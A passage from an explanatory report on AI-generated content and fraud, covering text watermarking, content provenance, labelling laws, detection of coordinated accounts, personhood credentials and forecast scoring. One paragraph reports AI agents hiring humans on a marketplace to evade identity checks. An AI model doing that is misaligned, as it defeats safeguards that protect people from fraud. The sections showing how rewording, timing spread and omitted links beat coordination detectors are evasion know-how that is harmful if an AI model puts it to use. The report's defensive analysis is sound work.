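The pattern may differ in other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers' essays in Czech were on average less predictable than native speakers', the reverse of the English result. According to *Style as a Confound* (2026), subject matter or academic conventions may explain some of the higher scores in English. Epoch AI tested text by well-known writers, and Jabarian and Imas broke down their results by genre and model, so neither test shows whether the bias persists.

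Editing causes a similar problem. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested detectors on human-written articles that language models had lightly polished. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of the Arabic articles in an ordinary test, but 88% of those polished with Mistral or Gemma, two open models. It's debatable whether all of these flags are errors, since AI did choose some of the words. But a site that deleted the flagged articles would be punishing people for using the equivalent of a spellchecker.

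The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) reports that some unreliable AI detectors steer people towards paying to have their writing "humanised".

### How SynthID-Text marks a model's output

A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that marks content as the output of a particular AI system. Google DeepMind published its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024 and uses it in Gemini. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from a list of possible ones, each with a probability. SynthID-Text changes the draw in four steps:

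1. It combines the last four tokens with a secret key.
2. The result gives every possible next token a string of thirty 0s and 1s that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. Candidate tokens, drawn from the model's own list, compete in pairs. A token with a 1 in the first position beats one with a 0, and chance settles ties. The winners meet in a second round, where the second position counts, and so on.
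4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome directly. The writing stays natural because every candidate is a token the model might have chosen anyway. In a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, users rated the watermarked and unwatermarked ones about equally.

To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the 0s and 1s for each token and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because it was written without regard to the key, and marked text averages higher.

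A simplified version with one round shows why length matters. When two different tokens compete, at least one has a 1 three times in four, so the winner has a 1 with probability 0.75. Often the model is almost sure what comes next and both candidates are the same token, so the probability stays at 0.5. If that happens half the time, marked text averages 0.625. Ordinary text of *n* tokens averages 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. If the tester accepts a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark performs as follows.

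| Length of text | Tokens | Share of marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 67 | 39% |
| 100 words | 133 | 72% |
| 500 words | 667 | over 99% |

Thirty rounds give more evidence than one, so the real system does better than this. It still works less well on short or very predictable text, and thorough rewriting or translation weakens the pattern.

The main limit of watermarking is that it can only identify text from a model that adds a watermark. Google can test for its own mark, but a reviewer might have used another company's chatbot. Text from the small models that Olejnik ran on an ordinary computer would carry no mark unless the person running them chose to add one.

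### Signed records under C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include large technology companies, publishes a standard for recording provenance, meaning where content came from and how it was changed. Users see this record under the name Content Credentials. When a camera, editing program or AI image generator that uses the standard creates a file, it writes a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when. It then calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and signs the list and the hash with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.

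If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that refers back to the first. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signatures. A mismatch means the file or the record has changed since it was signed.

The record is easy to lose, however, because it is only data attached to the file. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that C2PA makes tampering with the data evident but doesn't prevent its removal. A more durable version adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image, so a checker can find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. None of this helps much with reviews or forum comments, because pasting text into a web form doesn't carry over the original file's record.

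### The labelling laws

The European Union, China and California all require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but they don't cover the same things.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling rules | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks required since | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, for more companies since 30 September |
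| Do hidden marks cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some text about public affairs | Content that could confuse the public | No longer required |
| Duty on platforms to look for marks | None in this article | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that grace period has now ended. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the delay did not apply to the other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, according to the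 European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The EU's duty to put a visible label on AI-generated or modified text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An advice column by an invented expert could therefore escape the rule. Global Work and Travel, for example, said that its staff reviewed everything published under Jessie Chambers's name. EBU Spotlight (2026) overstates the rule when it says that the EU now requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content.

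China's rules require a visible label where AI content might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. They mark a post as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected if the platform itself detects signs of AI. These categories give readers some indication of how strong the evidence is. Providers may supply content without a visible label to users who ask for it and accept responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a log.

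California amended its AI disclosure law less than two months after it took effect. The amendment (CalMatters, *SB 1000*, 2026) removes the threshold of a million monthly users, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in the state. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, identifying the company, the system, the date and whether AI created or altered the content. They must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 for each day of violation, so ignoring one duty for a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest companies.

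The amendment also dropped the duty to let users add a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). He also admitted that some marks can't yet survive file compression, conversion or deliberate attack, although the law requires them to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Another law signed at the same time prohibits deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

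None of the California disclosures would apply to a fake review, a fictional gardener's tips or an invented poll, because these are text, which the National Law Review explicitly says is excluded. The disclosures would apply to portraits and videos of AI-generated doctors, provided the advertiser used a tool whose maker obeys the law.

### How often the marks reach a reader

A picture gets an AI label only if the AI tool marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform looks for the mark and acts on it. If each of these three steps worked 90% of the time, only 73% of AI pictures would get a label.

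Indicator has twice audited whether platforms label AI content. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* describes a 2025 test of 516 posts in which five large platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the reporter's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

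Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, Meta's generator marked a picture as synthetic in a data field that Instagram could read but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not check. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database found similar gaps with OpenAI's video app Sora, which attaches Content Credentials to every video.

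These tests used well-known tools, with no attempt to hide the marks, so a deliberate fraudster's content would be labelled less often.

Companies' tools for detecting their own AI output were also patchy when the EU and California rules took effect. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026). Seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the rest, only one had a tool that identified every image made by the company's own AI. Some companies may have added or improved detectors since, and California has now changed its requirements for these tools.

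### Genuine files and false claims

Even if every mark survived and every detector were perfect, many frauds would pass because people made the material. A detector that correctly labelled the Burke Institute's copied articles as human-written would have made the institute look better. Detectors would also flag honest reviews that customers had tidied up with a chatbot.

Polymarket's creators filmed themselves celebrating bets they had never placed. If their phones had signed the videos, the Content Credentials would have been valid and would have correctly shown that a camera recorded the scene and that nobody had altered the file.

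A missing mark is not evidence that a picture is genuine or fake. Most genuine pictures have none, because most cameras don't sign their files, and a fraudster's picture may have lost its mark or never had one. If labels become common enough for people to rely on them, unlabelled fakes may become more convincing.

Accurately labeling a portrait as AI-generated doesn't show whether the expert exists. Labels on all 40 faces used for Elizabeth Hartman, a nonexistent endocrinologist, would not have shown readers that she was invented, since a real doctor might also use an AI-generated portrait.

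## Verifying people, accounts and forecasting records

Some checks don't depend on how a claim is worded. People can use a medical register to see whether a doctor in an advert is licensed, no matter who or what made the advert. Investigators can compare accounts to see whether one operator runs them, and readers can ask whether a forecaster has shown every forecast or only the good ones.

### Checking an expert

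Expert networks sell investors conversations with specialists, so they lose customers if the specialists turn out to be fake. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, quotes the head of one network, GLG, as saying that investors now want "anybody who knows anything about AI". The demand has also attracted impostors, and the networks have added extra screening, identity checks and questions meant to trip up AI avatars. They also need a name and a bank account to pay each specialist, a requirement that has exposed fake reporters at some newsrooms.

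Editors have begun to copy some of these checks after impostors sold work under real journalists' names. In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reports hearing that the journal Science, which had published one of the impostors, now requires a video call with every journalist. Some editors ask the caller to touch their face and show the back of their monitor, in case an AI filter is generating the face. Looi's team plans to contact writers through a second channel as well as email.

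A passport check shows that a government issued a document in that name to someone with that face, but not that the person knows anything about hormones. A video call shows that someone with a certain face can answer questions live, but software may be generating both the face and the answers. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warned in *Personhood credentials* that AI was getting better at passing both kinds of check, and that fraudsters can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. Tests such as asking the caller to touch their face rely on a weakness in current software, so they may not work for long.

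Looking up someone's web presence is weaker still, because the person being checked may have written all of it. The Irish Examiner's *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale* describes how a stranger on LinkedIn recommended a job candidate, on paper a talented engineer, to Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security company. But a CV and a stranger's recommendation are easy to supply, as were Barbara Santini's online profiles.

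A checker can confirm a credential with the university or medical register that issued it, which the applicant doesn't control. This doesn't help if the applicant uses another real person's name, as the Burke Institute did with Radim Polčák. The checker then has to confirm that the person on the call is the one who earned the credential, for example by ringing the named professor through the university's switchboard. Digital credentials could automate this step. The university signs a statement about the degree with its private key and issues it to the holder's phone, which can then prove that it holds the credential, though the holder could still lend the phone to someone else.

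### What rewording hides

To find accounts under common control, investigators look for patterns that independent accounts rarely share, such as identical sentences, the same links or posts made at the same moment. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well this works when a language model writes the posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added invented campaigns, usually of ten channels each, to the dataset without posting anything on Telegram. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day, plus up to four that pushed a made-up story.

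Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Score if the campaign doesn't hide it | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53, with a new wording for each channel |
| Moment of posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54, with posts spread over six hours |
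| Shared links | 1.00 | No use, with the links left out |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94, with one vaguely worded post a day |

The detector that compared meaning also found campaigns that mixed English and Russian, so translation did not hide them. But its scores for the quiet campaigns overstate how well it identified their channels. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, to catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, it would also have flagged almost 17% of the genuine ones, or roughly 30 channels.

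These false alarms were unevenly distributed. In that case the detector flagged 30% of channels with an "alternative geopolitics" outlook, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared words, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble each other even without secret coordination. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence would silence some political communities more than others.

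The invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts, so the test may overstate or understate the detectors' performance. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also had a language model write the ordinary channels' posts. These posts were about 40 times more alike than the real channels' posts, and every detector failed. Using a single model for everything exaggerates the problem, but detectors could also become less effective on real platforms if more ordinary users write with chatbots.

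Varying the wording of posts doesn't help accounts hide reposting, which involves no new writing. According to Two Six Technologies, only 10% of the posts by covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2026 had original content. If the rest are mostly reposts, investigators can still compare which posts the accounts share.

Operators also leave traces in the software they use to post. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examines the apps behind 43 influence operations that Twitter, now X, took down between 2018 and 2021. One group of 48 apps, all with names that began with "erased" and ended in a number, served campaigns linked to 12 countries. The researchers think several clients rented the same service. The names are weak evidence, since Twitter itself may have given them to deleted apps. A single app that appeared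 in campaigns linked to ten countries is stronger evidence, though a popular commercial tool could also be used that widely.

Adding app data to a detector improved it modestly but consistently. X has since stopped giving outsiders this data. Platforms can also see the devices and internet addresses behind their accounts, so they are much better placed than researchers to tell when several accounts have the same owner.

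*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes looking for changes in an account's behavior over time, because coordinated accounts now vary their timing and language. This should be most useful against operators who buy old accounts. For example, a gardener's account that suddenly starts promoting a crypto coin is odd even if each post looks normal.

### Agreement that chance can't explain

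Two accounts that use the same hashtags may just be following the same news. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimate how much overlap chance would produce, and look for pairs of accounts with more. The method has four steps:

1. It counts how often each account used each hashtag, link or reposted message, and gives more weight to rare items. If *n* of *N* accounts used an item, its weight is ln(1 + N/n). Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them use has a weight of 1.1, and one that ten use has a weight of 4.6.
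2. It scores the similarity of each pair of accounts from 0 to 1.
3. It simulates pairs of equally active accounts that pick items at random, in proportion to their popularity, 100,000 times. The share of simulated pairs at least as similar as the real pair is the p-value, and a small one means that chance is a poor explanation.
4. It multiplies the p-values for hashtags, links and reposts, then those for all of an account's partners, and ranks the accounts by the result.

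A Cuban operation shows why the third step matters. Two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced that much overlap less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair, because people who post constantly use most of the popular hashtags.

The best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations that platforms had already identified. It scored perfectly on one Venezuelan operation but 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one. The test left out accounts with too little activity to compare. In a Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 covert accounts had enough, so the method would have missed most of the network even if it had classified those 124 perfectly.

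Small groups are inherently harder to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out how strongly a group's members must coordinate before any method can reliably notice them. For a fairly small group of *k* accounts among *n*, the threshold is approximately

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, this gives a detection threshold of 1.24 for a group of ten and 0.30 for a group of 100, so the smaller group can coordinate about four times as strongly without being noticed. Investigators can halve the threshold by combining four independent signals of equal strength, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts.

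Iannucci and colleagues also tested 26 known operations and found that software could almost always extract a tightly connected group of accounts, even when that group wasn't the operation. Such a group is therefore poor evidence of a conspiracy by itself. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that tests of bot detectors often exaggerate their accuracy by comparing bots with randomly chosen users. Comparing bots with genuine people who post just as often would be a harder and more realistic test.

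### How a personhood credential works

Platforms could also limit how many accounts one person can open. Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in August 2024, building on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. In their proposal, a person gets a credential and uses it as follows:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government agency, which checks that they are real and don't already have one of its credentials. The check has to involve something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person.
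2. The issuer puts a signed credential on the person's phone and keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym. It can calculate one by scrambling a secret number together with the forum's name, so the same person always gets the same pseudonym there, but an unrelated one on every other site.
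5. The credential expires, or the person has to prove regularly that they are still its holder.

The forum can now refuse a second account to the same pseudonym, and if it bans a troll, the troll can't return with the same credential. The forum doesn't learn the person's name, and the issuer doesn't learn which sites the person uses. A forum could also allow each person, say, three accounts.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. One person could then hold several credentials. If a site accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, an operator would need 205 people to run 1,024 personas. The design also assumes that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break advanced cryptography. The second assumption holds only until someone breaks the algorithms, so issuers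 need a way to replace them.

The largest such system is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that people can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an iris scan by a device called the Orb, and that each business decides which level to require. Only the iris scan gives the full "proof of human", and there are too few Orbs to support the launch described in EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

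World said in July 2026 that it had verified more than 18 million people, who had used their World IDs over 475 million times, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. That is about 26 uses per person. Those users were about 0.2% of the world's population, and roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America, so a forum that required an iris scan would shut out nearly all its users. Businesses mostly offer World ID as an option. In April, Tinder was expanding a trial in which people can prove that a real person is behind their profile, Zoom planned to use World ID on video calls, and DocuSign was testing it for signatures.

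### Renting, exclusion and anonymity

A credential shows that a person obtained it, but not who is using it now. Adler and colleagues expect that if credentials are easy to rent out, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that World ID's limits hold only if people can't sell or share their credentials.

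People already sell this kind of help. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire human workers. Some of the jobs involve credential fraud or evading identity checks, at a median price of $25. At that price, 1,024 rented identities would cost about $25,600, compared with about $100 for phone checks on the same number of X accounts. That cost would deter a kettle seller but not the Morocoin clubs, which allegedly took more than that from a typical victim.

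Some apps use people's accounts without their knowledge. Pote and colleagues connected a new Twitter account to an app for a family of web games called RoundYearFun. The app made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts, without any notification. A personhood credential would not have stopped this, because a real person had opened the account.

Frequent checks make renting harder but can reduce privacy. World's usual face check takes place on the user's phone, but *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that would move a face check to a protected part of a cloud server, which would have access to the raw images. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong have ordered World to suspend activities over its handling of biometric data, Fintech News Singapore reports.

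Government credentials avoid the iris scan but give the state more power. *Clear Human Web* proposes tokens based on the official identity in Europe's digital wallets, and acknowledges that this would exclude residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device. A government could also revoke someone's identity, after which their tokens would run out. Using several issuers would reduce this danger only if sites accept more than one and people can get the alternatives.

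Personhood credentials could both protect and discourage anonymous speech. They reveal much less than uploading a passport, and Adler and colleagues fear that platforms overrun by bots will demand passports instead. But whistleblowers have to trust that the issuer and the site can't link their records to identify them. Those who don't will stay silent, and nobody will notice the missing posts. The paper's three corresponding authors are from OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products add to the problem that personhood credentials are meant to solve, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

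The fairest use of a credential is probably as an optional badge, or as a condition for activities where the number of people taking part matters, such as voting on reviews. Readers could still see posts by people without a credential. The badge would not verify a person's claim to be a doctor.

### Forecasts that can't be backdated

A forecaster can prove that a forecast came before the event by publishing it somewhere that records the time and doesn't let them edit it. To keep the forecast secret until later, they can publish a commitment instead. For example, they write "Share X will close above £10 on 1 June", add a long random number, and run the result through a hash function to get a short code, which they post in March. In June they reveal the text and the number, and anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

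The random number is necessary because there are only two likely forecasts here, "above" and "below". Without it, a reader could hash both and see which one matched.

A commitment stops backdating but not selective disclosure. Someone with 1,024 personas can publish 1,024 codes and reveal only the forecast that turned out right, and nobody can tell that the other 1,023 codes came from the same person. They could also combine all the forecasts into one published code and later prove that it included the correct one without revealing the rest.

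A site can make forecasters reveal an account's complete history by numbering its forecasts, so that gaps are visible, and giving the worst possible score to any they withhold. But a person can still abandon a losing account and open another. Every trade on Polymarket is public, yet one person can run thousands of wallets. A person's losses stay visible only if each person has one record, which requires something like a personhood credential or an ordinary identity check.

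### Scoring forecasters

The share of correct calls is a poor score, because someone who says 51% gets as much credit as someone who says 99%. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

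Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if the forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p*, which makes the first part zero. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

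Proper scoring doesn't stop people from choosing easy questions. Someone who gives 95% to events that happen 95% of the time gets an average Brier score of about 0.05, which looks far better than 0.21 but may involve no skill. Someone other than the forecaster should therefore set the questions, and the fairest comparison is between people who answered the same ones.

The record also has to be long. Suppose a forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right where guessing would get half. It takes about 150 independent calls to have an 80% chance of telling this person from a guesser, with the usual 5% risk of mistaking a guesser for a skilled forecaster. If the forecaster was picked for having the best record among 1,024 people, it takes about 560, because the luckiest guesser in a large crowd also has a very good record. Forecasts about ten bank shares in the same week count as little more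 than one independent call.

A simpler protection is to test the top forecasters again. In the forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015, the winning team identified the top 2% of its forecasters after the first year. Those forecasters did well again in the following years, which lucky guessers would not have done.

Multiple accounts can defeat even a proper scoring rule if only the top places win prizes. Someone with enough accounts could enter every combination of 0% and 100% answers, like the operator whose personas cover every sequence of market moves, and one account would beat every honest forecaster. Organisers have to find out who the winners are to pay them, which helps against this.

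Metaculus, a site where people forecast events, mostly with no money at stake, limits people to one account each in its tournaments. Since 2024 it has also run separate contests for bots, in which people may not adjust the bots' forecasts by hand. Its main ranking compares forecasters with others who answered the same questions. It divides each forecaster's total score by a minimum number of questions, even if they answered fewer, so a few lucky forecasts aren't enough to lead the ranking. The rule against extra accounts is harder to enforce outside the prize contests, since one person can easily get several email addresses.
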